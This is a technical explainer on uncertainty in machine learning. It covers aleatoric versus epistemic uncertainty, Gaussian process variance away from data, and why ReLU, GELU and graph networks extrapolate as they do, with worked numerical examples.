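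A blog post, *Distributional Uncertainty*, draws almost that conclusion for unknown classes. A classifier with three classes cannot correctly classify an image from a fourth, however much it trains, so the post treats the uncertainty as aleatoric for that classifier. Adding an "undefined" class, with matching examples, makes the uncertainty epistemic. "Aleatoric" seems a poor fit for the airplane in front of the cat-and-dog classifier, since there is nothing random about what an airplane is. But the post does identify a real gap, because a posterior over models that can only output "cat" or "dog" contains no model that could output "airplane", and collecting more images of cats and dogs will not add one.

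### Starting from the decision instead

Bickford Smith and colleagues think these difficulties all arise because researchers use two words for too many quantities. They say researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness of the process that generated the training data, the randomness of the test data, the average entropy in the formula above, and the entropy that the model's prediction would still have after infinite data. For the coin with two heads, the average entropy is 0.72 bit before the first toss, and the other three are zero.

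"Epistemic" is also ambiguous. It can refer to uncertainty about the parameters, to the mutual information, or to how much the prediction's entropy would fall with infinite data. Uncertainty about a parameter may not affect a prediction. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero on every garden photograph, uncertainty about its coefficient has no effect on the predictions for those photographs.

They argue that mutual information is best seen as an estimate of the long-run fall in entropy, and often a poor one. For the unexamined coin, the estimate is 0.28 bit, but the actual fall is zero if the coin turns out to be fair and a full bit if it has two heads. They measured such errors after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations in simple models for which the exact answer can be computed. The estimate could be far off with few observations, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use mutual information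 when data are scarce. It improved as data accumulated, because the model needed more observations to simulate its future data well.

Their replacement begins with a decision. Let $\ell(a, z)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$, and let $p_n$ be the model's beliefs after $n$ examples. The best action $a^*$ has the lowest expected loss under those beliefs, and the uncertainty is the loss one still expects from taking it:

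$$h[p_n] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p_n}[\ell(a, z)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_n}[\ell(a^*, z)].$$

If the action is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, the best action is the mean and $h$ is the variance. If the action is to give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, the best action is to report $p_n$ and $h$ is the entropy. Variance and entropy, the two standard measures, therefore correspond to different decisions, and there is no reason to expect either to suit everybody.

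For example, suppose that the garden camera controls a cat flap, and that letting a dog in means a loss of 10 and shutting a cat out a loss of 1. If the chance of a dog is $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ with the flap open and $1-p$ with it shut. The smaller of the two is highest at $p = 1/11$, so by this measure uncertainty is greatest when the chance of a dog is about 9%. At 50:50 the better choice is to keep the flap shut, and the expected loss is lower. Entropy is instead highest at 50:50.

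Bickford Smith and colleagues then divide the uncertainty according to what further data would do:

$$h[p_n] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{reducible}}.$$

The expectation is over the data that a stated collection plan would actually produce, and $p_\infty$ is what the chosen learning method would produce given unlimited data from that plan. This settles several of the hard cases by requiring people to specify both the plan and the method. The straight line's error is irreducible if the method can fit only straight lines, but reducible if it can also fit curves. Uncertainty about infrared photographs may be reducible if the plan includes the neighbour's camera, but there is no reason to expect this if it includes only the garden's camera.

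However, nobody can compute the result exactly, because that would require infinite data and access to the true process that will generate future examples. In practice, a model has to stand in for that process. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore advise focusing more on estimating the effect of a limited amount of new data than on the infinite limit. They also warn that a model's uncertainty is subjective, and that deciding whether to trust it requires comparing it with outside data. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, also derives measures of uncertainty from loss functions, and extends them to systems that generate images, audio and text.

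### The case for keeping the two words

The decision-based scheme still separates uncertainty that more data can remove from uncertainty that more data cannot, so it revises the aleatoric-epistemic distinction more than it refutes it. It also requires a loss function and a plan for collecting data, and someone building a general-purpose warning system may have neither.

Engineers have kept the terms while accepting that they overlap. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain. A longer record improves the description but does not make the wind less variable. A designer who merged the two kinds of uncertainty would not know whether to wait for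 more measurements or build a stronger frame.

Heiss and colleagues found a practical use for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They adjust an ensemble's predictions with two numbers, one that makes each network more or less confident and one that widens or narrows the disagreement between networks. On text-classification tasks, this lowered the average log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods. An ensemble of five networks adjusted this way could do better than an ensemble of 50 with a single adjustment for overall confidence. The gain shows that the two numbers have different effects, but it does not prove that either measures the true randomness or the true ignorance.

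Mutual information is also useful in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that selecting examples by mutual information worked better than selecting them by total entropy, even where mutual information was the worse estimate of the long-run fall in entropy. They attribute this to mutual information more closely tracking how much information the next example will provide about the model's parameters, since short-term gains matter in active learning.

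The ICLR Blogposts essay recommends keeping both words as rough labels and stating each time exactly which quantity is meant. That advice matters most for Kendall and Gal's 2017 claim that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples far from the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues list this claim among the misleading ideas in the literature. It does not follow from the definitions, since the straight line fitted to $x^2$ had almost no epistemic uncertainty at $x = 3$. Whether it holds depends on which functions the model allows where it has no data.

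## Why a lack of data in a region raises epistemic uncertainty

Each training example rules out the functions that don't fit it. The remaining functions must give similar outputs in a region with many examples, but may give very different outputs in a region with none. Measures of epistemic uncertainty are meant to capture this variation.

Suppose the household's cat flap weighs each visitor, and its software is limited to rules of the form "anything heavier than $t$ kilograms is a dog". The cats have weighed up to 5 kg and the dogs between 9 and 20 kg, which rules out thresholds below 5 and above 9. For a new animal of 7 kg, some of the remaining rules give "cat" and others "dog". Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the established term "version space" for the set of rules that fit all the data. The prediction for a new input is the set of answers those rules give.

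A 40 kg animal is much further from any weight the flap has recorded, but all the remaining rules classify it as a dog, so there is no uncertainty. The software could also allow rules under which an animal is a dog only if its weight lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold could then be anywhere above 20 kg, so some rules that fit the data would classify the 40 kg animal as a dog and others would not.

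Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with rectangles drawn around one class of points. The data determine the class of two of their three test points if the rectangles' sides must be parallel to the axes, but of none if the rectangles may tilt. They write that, in general, more restrictive assumptions lead to less uncertainty. A lack of data therefore raises epistemic uncertainty only if the model allows functions that all fit the data but differ where there are no data.

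### A Gaussian process with one observation

Gaussian processes allow an exact calculation of this effect. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel, $k(x, x')$, is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

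which gives every value a prior variance of 1. The textbook chapter *Regression* describes the length scale $\ell$ as roughly how far one has to move before the function can change significantly. With $\ell = 1$, the values at two inputs 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.88, and at two inputs 3 apart only 0.01.

One could find the posterior by drawing functions from the prior and throwing away those that miss the data. The chapter notes that this would be very slow, and that algebra gives the same result. If $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds those between the new input and each training input, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, the posterior variance is

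$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x) \mid D] = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(x).$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the part that the data remove.

Suppose that there is a single noiseless observation at $x = 0$ and that $\ell = 1$. The formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x) \mid D] = 1 - k(x, 0)^2 = 1 - e^{-x^2}.$$

The variance is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at $x = 0.5$, 0.63 at $x = 1$ and 0.9999 at $x = 3$. At $x = 3$, the observation has removed almost none of the prior uncertainty.

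Now add a measurement at $x = 3$ with a noise variance of 0.1. The variance of the function's value there falls from almost 1 to

$$\frac{1 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.09.$$

Epistemic uncertainty is called "reducible" because more measurements can lower it. Ten such measurements would reduce the epistemic variance to about 0.01, but the noise in an eleventh would still have an aleatoric variance of 0.1.

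The posterior standard deviation also has a meaning that does not involve probability. A kernel assigns each function a norm, which is larger for functions that are larger or rougher. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that, for noiseless data, the posterior standard deviation at $x$ equals the largest possible error in the prediction there if the true function has a norm of at most 1. In the example with one observation, two functions of norm 1 are both zero at $x = 0$, so observing the value there cannot distinguish them, even though one is almost 1 at $x = 3$ and the other almost −1.

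*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) attributes the growth of a Gaussian process's uncertainty away from the data to a kernel based on distance. It adds that the reliability of the uncertainty estimate depends on the kernel, its settings and the function itself. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook, plots a Gaussian process and calls this growth "a property of epistemic uncertainty", though it would be more accurate to call it a property of this kind of kernel.

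### How fast the uncertainty grows

The length scale determines how far an observation's influence reaches. The table shows the variance at three distances from a single noiseless observation.

| Length scale | 0.5 away | 1 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

*Regression* points out that the posterior variance depends only on where the observations are, so measuring 0 or 50 at the same input leaves the same uncertainty. The error bars will not widen even if 50 is extremely improbable under the prior. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* concludes that a 95% interval will contain the truth 95% of the time only if the true function is a draw from the assumed prior. It recommends using the observed values to choose the kernel, for example by finding the kernel settings that make those values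 most probable.

*Regression* fits models with different length scales to artificial data generated with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With the length scale fixed at 0.3, the best fit has almost no noise and error bars that grow rapidly between points. With the length scale fixed at 3, the best estimate of the noise standard deviation rises to 0.89, because the function varies too slowly to fit the data and the remaining variation is counted as noise. The data are clearly more probable under the true length scale than under either alternative.

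So the data partly influence how fast the uncertainty grows. They show how quickly the function varies where there are observations, but using the same length scale elsewhere is a further assumption. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise write that the kernel's parameters largely determine the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

### Gaps between data and regions beyond them

According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), model uncertainty is low where training points are dense and should increase where they are sparse. The notes illustrate this with a model fitted to a sine wave between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, whose uncertainty grows outside that range. They also list gaps within a training set as a source of uncertainty. A gap has data on both sides, unlike a region beyond all the data, though both can be equally far from the nearest example.

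In the Gaussian process with observations at 0 and 3, the points $x = 1.5$ and $x = 4.5$ are equally far from the nearest observation, but the first lies midway between the observations and the second lies beyond them. With a length scale of 1, the variances at the two points are similar, at 0.80 and 0.90. With a length scale of 3, they are 0.06 and 0.25. The longer length scale makes the function smoother, so the observations constrain it more tightly between them than beyond them.

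The difference becomes greater as data accumulate. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* defines the fill distance $h$ as the radius of the largest hole in the data near $x$. For noiseless data in $d$ dimensions, and a kernel with smoothness $s$, the variance is at most

$$C\, h^{2s-d}$$

once the hole is small enough, where $C$ is a constant and $2s$ is greater than $d$. So the variance goes to zero as the hole closes, whichever kernel of this type one chose. But holes close slowly in high dimensions. On an evenly spaced grid, halving $h$ takes twice as many points with one input variable and about a thousand times as many with ten.

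More examples from the training distribution can only fill gaps inside its support. How much we can learn from them about the function outside the support depends on the kernel, even with unlimited data. Suppose that all the observations are noiseless and lie at or just below $x = 0$, and that we want to predict the value at $x = 3$. We could use the squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, or $k(x, x') = e^{-|x-x'|}$, which gives functions so jagged that they have no slope anywhere.

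With the jagged kernel, the observation at 0 leaves a variance of $1 - e^{-6}$, or 0.998, at $x = 3$. Any number of observations at negative inputs leaves it unchanged, because they carry no information about the other side once the value at 0 is known. With the squared exponential kernel, observations packed tightly together reveal the slope, the curvature and so on, and its functions are so smooth that these eventually determine the value at 3. In the limit of ever tighter packing, ten observations bring the variance there down to 0.41, and twenty bring it down to 0.001. (Even slight measurement noise would spoil this, since it swamps the tiny differences between neighbouring values.)

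Both kernels start with a variance of 1 everywhere and see the same data, but the variance at $x = 3$ falls almost to zero under one kernel and barely changes under the other. Observations near 0 can't show that the smoothness continues as far as 3. For the garden camera, more garden photographs will eventually correct a poor choice of prior for garden photographs, but for infrared photographs the prior may matter as much after a million garden photographs as after a hundred.

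### A straight line with too little doubt

Bayesian regression on a line through the origin shows what happens when the model allows too few functions. Let $x$ be the weight on a spring in kilograms and $y$ its extension in centimetres, and assume that

$$y = wx + \text{noise},$$

where the slope $w$ has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. Someone hangs 1 kg on the spring 100 times. The noise variance is 0.01 and the measurements average 1 cm. The posterior variance of the slope is then

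$$\left(1 + \frac{100 \times 1^2}{0.01}\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{10{,}001} \approx 0.0001,$$

so its standard deviation is about 0.01. The prediction at $x$ is $wx$, so its standard deviation is $0.01x$. For a weight of 10 kg, the model predicts an extension of 10 cm with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, although nobody has hung more than 1 kg on the spring.

If the spring stiffens as it stretches, so its true extension is $\sqrt{x}$, it stretches 1 cm under 1 kg, as the measurements show, but only 3.16 cm under 10 kg. The prediction is then off by 68 standard deviations. Collecting more data at 1 kg makes the problem worse, because after 10,000 measurements the standard deviation at 10 kg falls to 0.01 cm while the error stays the same.

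The uncertainty grows with $x$, not with distance from the data. At 0.5 kg, where there are no measurements, the standard deviation is 0.005 cm, half its value at 1 kg, where there are 100 measurements. At 0 kg it is zero, because every line in the model passes through the origin.

Adding one term to the model greatly changes the result. Suppose that $f(x) = w_1 x + w_2 x^2$, with a prior variance of 1 for each coefficient. Measurements at 1 kg give information only about the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so the difference between the coefficients remains as uncertain as before. The table gives one standard deviation of epistemic uncertainty for three models after the same 100 measurements.

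| Model | Extension at 1 kg | Extension at 10 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |
| Line plus a squared term | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 55 ± 64 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 1 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 1 |

No test at 1 kg could distinguish the three models, yet their standard deviations at 10 kg range from 0.1 to 64. At 10 kg, the Gaussian process has returned to its prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The user can tell from this that the data no longer help, but the size of the error bar was chosen at the start. A true extension of 3.16 cm would lie more than three standard deviations from the prediction.

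The most restrictive model is not always the worst. If the spring does follow a straight line, the true extension is 10 cm. The linear model's prediction is then exactly right, and the Gaussian process's prediction is off by ten standard deviations.

The line is an extreme case of a model that is a weighted sum of $m$ fixed functions. Such a model has only $m$ weights to learn, and enough data in one place can determine them all. The model then underestimates its uncertainty away from the data, which researchers call variance starvation (*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, 2026). The squared exponential kernel avoids this because it corresponds to a sum of infinitely many functions. *Gaussian Process Regression under Computational and Epistemic Misspecification* (2023) uses the term "epistemic misspecification" for a kernel that is wrong because the person choosing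 it did not know enough about the function. A posterior calculated within that model does not account for this ignorance about the model itself.

Even a flexible model may underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of neural networks on artificial data. On the left side of the input range, the true curve oscillated rapidly with very little noise. Neural networks can represent such a curve, but regularisation, which favours simpler functions during training, kept these networks from learning it. The ensemble overestimated the noise there, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no estimate based on the spread of predictions can include an error that all the predictions share, because measuring that error would require knowing the true function.

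### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning can use the posterior variance to request labels where uncertainty is highest, as *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) notes. For a Gaussian process, a measurement at an input with variance $v$ provides

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{v}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits of information about the function. This is the mutual information between the measurement and the function. In the example with one observation at 0 and a noise variance of 0.1, a measurement at $x = 0.5$ would provide 0.84 bit and one at $x = 3$ would provide 1.73 bits. The rule therefore favours the unexplored region.

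It can favour such regions too much. A measurement at $x = 1{,}000$ would also provide 1.73 bits, but if all future inputs lie between 0 and 2, it would not improve any prediction. A measurement at $x = 1$ would provide 1.44 bits, but would cut the variance there from 0.63 to 0.09. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues criticise the usual rule for ignoring which inputs will occur. They propose choosing examples by how much they are expected to reveal about the predictions people will need. The household would then label strange photographs only if doing so improved predictions for the photographs it expects to get.

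Both rules rely on the model's estimate of what it has left to learn. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derives three criteria for choosing data and warns that all three assume the set of candidate functions is correct, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

If the spring can be tested with weights of up to 10 kg, the straight-line model has its highest variance at 10 kg, so it is sensible to measure there, as the rule specifies. Suppose the result is 3.16 cm. The best slope drops from 1 to 0.66, and the model now predicts 6.6 cm at 10 kg and 0.66 cm at 1 kg. Both predictions are wrong, and the one at 1 kg contradicts the average of 100 measurements. Yet the standard deviation at 10 kg falls from 0.10 to 0.07 cm. A plot of the line against the measurements would clearly show the misfit, but the posterior variance cannot reflect it because its formula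 does not include the measured extensions.

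## What a network predicts beyond its data

Far from its data, a Gaussian process returns to the prior mean and variance that its user chose. A neural network has no such explicit default. Its predictions there depend on its activation functions, its architecture and the weights found by gradient descent.

### Why a ReLU network ends in straight lines

In a network with a single input $x$ and one layer of ReLU units, each unit outputs $\max(0, wx + b)$, which is zero on one side of the point $x = -b/w$ and a straight line on the other. The network's output is a weighted sum of these functions, so its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at bends, where a unit switches on or off. A unit in a second layer takes such a graph as its input and can add a bend only where the graph crosses zero, which each straight piece does at most once. The number of bends therefore stays finite however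 many layers the network has, and beyond the last bend the output continues in a straight line indefinitely.

With many inputs, the pieces become regions of input space, and the output is linear within each. There are finitely many regions, so a straight path away from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves.

The following network of four units fits $x^2$ between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12 \max(0, -x) + \max(0, -x - \tfrac12).$$

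The network matches $x^2$ exactly at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and is off by at most 0.0625 between those points. Its last bend is at 0.5, and from there its slope is 1.5. At $x = 3$ it predicts $1 + 1.5 \times 2 = 4$, but the true value is 9. At $x = 10$ it predicts 14.5 instead of 100.

More units make the fit between −1 and 1 as good as one likes. The table repeats the construction with shorter pieces.

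| Units | Largest error between −1 and 1 | Slope beyond 1 | Prediction at $x = 3$ | Error at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 1.90 | 4.80 | 4.20 |
| 200 | 0.000025 | 1.99 | 4.98 | 4.02 |

Going from 4 to 200 units makes the largest error inside the training range 2,500 times smaller, but the error at $x = 3$ falls only from 5 to about 4. Adding units cannot reduce it below 4, because the network's final slope approaches 2, the slope of $x^2$ at the edge of the data. Predicting 9 would require a final slope of 4, but the slope of $x^2$ never exceeds 2 between −1 and 1.

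### Which function gradient descent finds

These networks are hand-made, and training might put the bends elsewhere. An extra unit that stays silent on all the data could bend the function anywhere outside them, as the garden example showed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, asked which function gradient descent actually finds. They measured success by the extrapolation error. If $g$ is the true function, $\ell$ the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ a distribution over inputs outside the training support, the extrapolation error of a network $f$ is

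$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\ell(f(x), g(x))\big].$$

This is the same kind of average as a test loss, except that every input comes from outside the support.

Their main theorem applies in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimally small steps. A training step that changes the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$, in proportion to

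$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. In a very wide network each weight hardly moves, so $K$ stays practically constant during training. Fitting the network then amounts to regression with the fixed kernel $K$, much like computing the mean of a Gaussian process.

Theorem 1 concerns two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in this regime. For any direction $v$ and any step $h > 0$,

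$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within $\epsilon$ of $\beta_v$ at a distance $t$ of order $1/\epsilon$. Counting bends could not give this result, because an infinitely wide network need not have a last bend. The rate makes sense if one asks how many units have yet to switch. A unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ switches at $t = -b/(w \cdot v)$, so it can switch beyond $t$ only if $w \cdot v$ is smaller than $|b|/t$ in size. With random weights, the share of such units falls roughly as $1/t$.

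Finite-width networks behaved similarly. Xu and colleagues tested more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings, with 5,000 random directions for each. They recorded about 100 predictions along each direction, starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. They report in the main text that the line always explained more than 99% of the variance ($R^2 > 0.99$), but in the appendix they report this for more than 96% of the results. A straight line fitted to a perfect parabola over the same distances would have an $R^2$ of about 0.96, so the 0.99 threshold is high enough to rule out a network that has learned $x^2$, but not one whose predictions curve slightly.

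The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, even with 20,000 training examples. With some training settings but not others, they could extrapolate $|x_1| + \dots + |x_d|$, which bends at the origin but is straight along every ray from it. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) later extended the linear result from two-layer networks to networks of any depth.

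### Straight targets still need data in every direction

A network that continues in straight lines beyond its data should do well if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in the NTK regime. Their Theorem 2 assumes a linear target, $g(x) = \beta \cdot x$, and a training support with a connected part that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. Under these assumptions, the network converges to the target everywhere as the number of examples grows, even arbitrarily far from the training data.

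In $d$ dimensions, $2d$ examples are enough if one lies on each side of the origin along each of $d$ perpendicular axes. Xu and colleagues checked this by computing the infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

Linear regression can learn the slope of a line through the origin from positive inputs alone. A ReLU network can have different slopes for positive and negative inputs, so it can't distinguish $x$ from $|x|$ if it sees only positive examples. In the experiments, errors grew much larger when the training data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations do harm for the same reason. If camels appear only in deserts, the training set has no examples in the direction "camel without desert".

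*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) applies a similar idea to the features that a network learns, and predicts failure when new inputs use feature directions that the training data do not. A network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 separated those digits into clear clusters but left 5 to 9 mixed together.

### Smooth units

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. The tanh and sigmoid functions level off on both sides, and Dakhmouche and Gorji proved in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) that the output of a one-input network of such units approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves beyond the training data. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well if the training range was wide enough to show it levelling off, but failed on other targets. Two-layer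 networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones failed because stacking quadratic units produces polynomials of higher degree.

Many transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use the GELU, $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A GELU unit is close to zero far to the left and close to $x$ far to the right, so one might expect a GELU network to flatten out on one side. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, showed why it usually does not. A unit with a negative input weight is a mirror image, and two mirrored units add up to

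$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) + \mathrm{GELU}(-x) = x\,\mathrm{erf}\big(x/\sqrt{2}\big).$$

The error function, erf, goes from −1 to 1, so the sum approaches $|x|$ on both sides.

A GELU network trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3 had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. These two groups gave it final slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. It predicted about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$, but the true value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 networks of different widths, 14 had outputs that grew without limit on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, and its output flattened out on the left. The output of a sigmoid network trained on the same data levelled off near 20 and 23.

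### Inputs that change without growing

The results on straight lines describe inputs that move further and further out along a ray. Photographs cannot move outward indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum. An infrared photograph is a different kind of image from a daytime one, but its pixel values are no larger.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied such changes in images and text, including rotated digits, added noise and sketches of familiar objects. They trained a second model to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, and measured how unusual the new inputs were by how well it did this. As the inputs became more unusual, the networks' predictions moved closer to a constant, which was roughly the best single answer to give without seeing the input. For squared error, that is the average of the training answers.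 For $x^2$ between −1 and 1, it would be 1/3, the same prediction the straight-line model gave earlier.

The trend appeared on eight datasets, with three loss functions, and in both convolutional networks and transformers. Kang and colleagues traced it to the later layers, where unusual inputs produced smaller signals because the weights respond mainly to combinations of features found in the training data. The output then came mostly from the constants added in each layer, which approximated the best single answer for all inputs. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network, and say they cannot yet predict exactly when the pattern will hold.

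Their theoretical analysis keeps all inputs within a distance of 1 from the origin, whereas Xu and colleagues let the distance go to infinity, so the two sets of results do not conflict. Rocha and colleagues add that many modern networks rescale the signals between layers, which also prevents unlimited growth. They restrict their claim about divergence to networks that predict an unbounded number without this rescaling. A constant prediction follows the true function no better than a straight line does, and the error may be harder to recognise because the constant looks like an ordinary answer.

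### Building in the right operation

Some networks do extrapolate functions that are far from linear. Graph networks are the best-studied case. A graph consists of nodes and edges, such as towns and the roads between them. A graph network stores numbers for each node and repeatedly uses a small ordinary network to update them from the numbers of neighbouring nodes.

To find shortest paths, the Bellman–Ford algorithm also works by repeated updates. Let $d_v^{(k)}$ be the shortest distance from the start to town $v$ using at most $k$ roads, and let $w_{uv}$ be the length of the road from $u$ to $v$. Then

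$$d_v^{(k)} = \min_u \big( d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv} \big),$$

where $u$ ranges over the neighbours of $v$ and $v$ itself, with a road of length zero. If a graph network takes the minimum over neighbours, the small network inside it has only to learn addition, which is linear. Most graph networks take a sum instead, and the small network then has to imitate the minimum.

Xu and colleagues trained two versions of a network, one with a built-in minimum and one with a sum, on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths from 1 to 5. They tested both on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with lengths of up to 10. Only the version with the minimum extrapolated well, although the choice mattered much less within the training range. They also proved that a network with a built-in maximum learns the right function for finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has, if the training graphs are varied enough.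 Training only on rings does not meet this condition, because every node in a ring has two neighbours.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect. In a simulation of bodies attracting one another, Xu and colleagues replaced an empty input for each pair with the mass of one body times the separation vector, divided by the cube of the distance. This added no information, because the network could already have computed it from the positions and masses. But the function left to learn was nearly linear, and predictions improved for masses and distances outside the training range.

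Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a stronger result for networks with a built-in minimum operation. They used a few small training graphs and a loss that penalises every non-zero weight. For small enough $\epsilon$, a network whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value has a relative error of at most $M\epsilon$ on any graph, where $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The guarantee covers graphs of any size, but only a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps. In practice they trained with a smoother penalty, and reported that gradient descent found solutions of this kind.

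Designers can also add multiplication. Wu and colleagues proved that networks whose layers multiply signals together extrapolate as polynomials of a degree no higher than the number of factors. With one input, examples at 1 and −1 are enough for their degree-two network to recover $x^2$ everywhere. With several inputs, the examples specified in their theorem are too few to determine the cross terms, since $x_1 x_2$ is zero at all of them. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists many recent language models that multiply signals in this way, so the theorem about straight lines does not directly apply to them.

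All these remedies depend on knowing which operation to build in. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained networks on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. A network that received $x$ and one that received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ both had an error of 0.3% within the training range. In the test range, the first had an error of 155.9% and the second still had an error of 0.3%. The second network did well because every new $x$ gives a pair of input values that also occurs in the training range. But a five-term polynomial also matches the sine closely between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and it rises to about 800 at $3\pi$. If that polynomial had been the true function, the network with sine and cosine inputs would have had an error of 99.8%.

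Aguilar and colleagues proved a limit on how well anyone can choose between two such candidates from the training range alone. If their typical difference there is $\epsilon$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and there are $n$ examples, no test can identify both candidates correctly with a probability above

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right).$$

With 100 examples, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, the fraction in brackets is $10 \times 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.25$ and the limit is about 60%, which is close to chance. More examples raise the limit if the candidates differ at all within the range, but if they differ only outside it, the probability stays at 50%.

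In another experiment, the candidates were $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$, which agree at 1 and 2 and are close in between. At $x = 10$ they are 100 and 262,144. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of both $x$ and $y$ followed $x^2$ beyond the data with an error of 3.2% when the data came from $x^2$. Because of the choice of coordinates, it still followed $x^2$ when the data came from the exponential, with an error of 5.6% relative to $x^2$ and 99.8% relative to the exponential.

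Even with the right structure, a network may fail to extrapolate. An ordinary network that received the same logarithms had an error of 83.3% on $x^2$, because it did not continue the line. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) describes a network designed so that one setting of its weights solved the task exactly. In some versions, training found that setting only if the initial weights were very close to it, and small changes to a version that worked stopped training from converging. Putting the known equations into the loss instead of the architecture is not reliable either. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) cites several studies in which networks trained this way extrapolated poorly.

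### Does only an exact mechanism extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. By this they mean that the representation's parts and operations correspond to the mechanism's and preserve its relations for every admissible input. A program that squares its input meets this criterion for $x^2$, but a piecewise linear fit to the curve does not, however small its error.

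A chain of straight pieces fitted to a curve is already wrong at most points inside the training range. If a piece of width $h$ joins two points on a curve with second derivative $f''$, its largest error is $h^2 f''/8$, and shifting the piece can at best halve that. In 24 training runs on $x^2$, the largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the smallest possible for the number of pieces used. More data helped mainly by improving where the bends were. With twelve units, going from 5 to 150 examples cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12.

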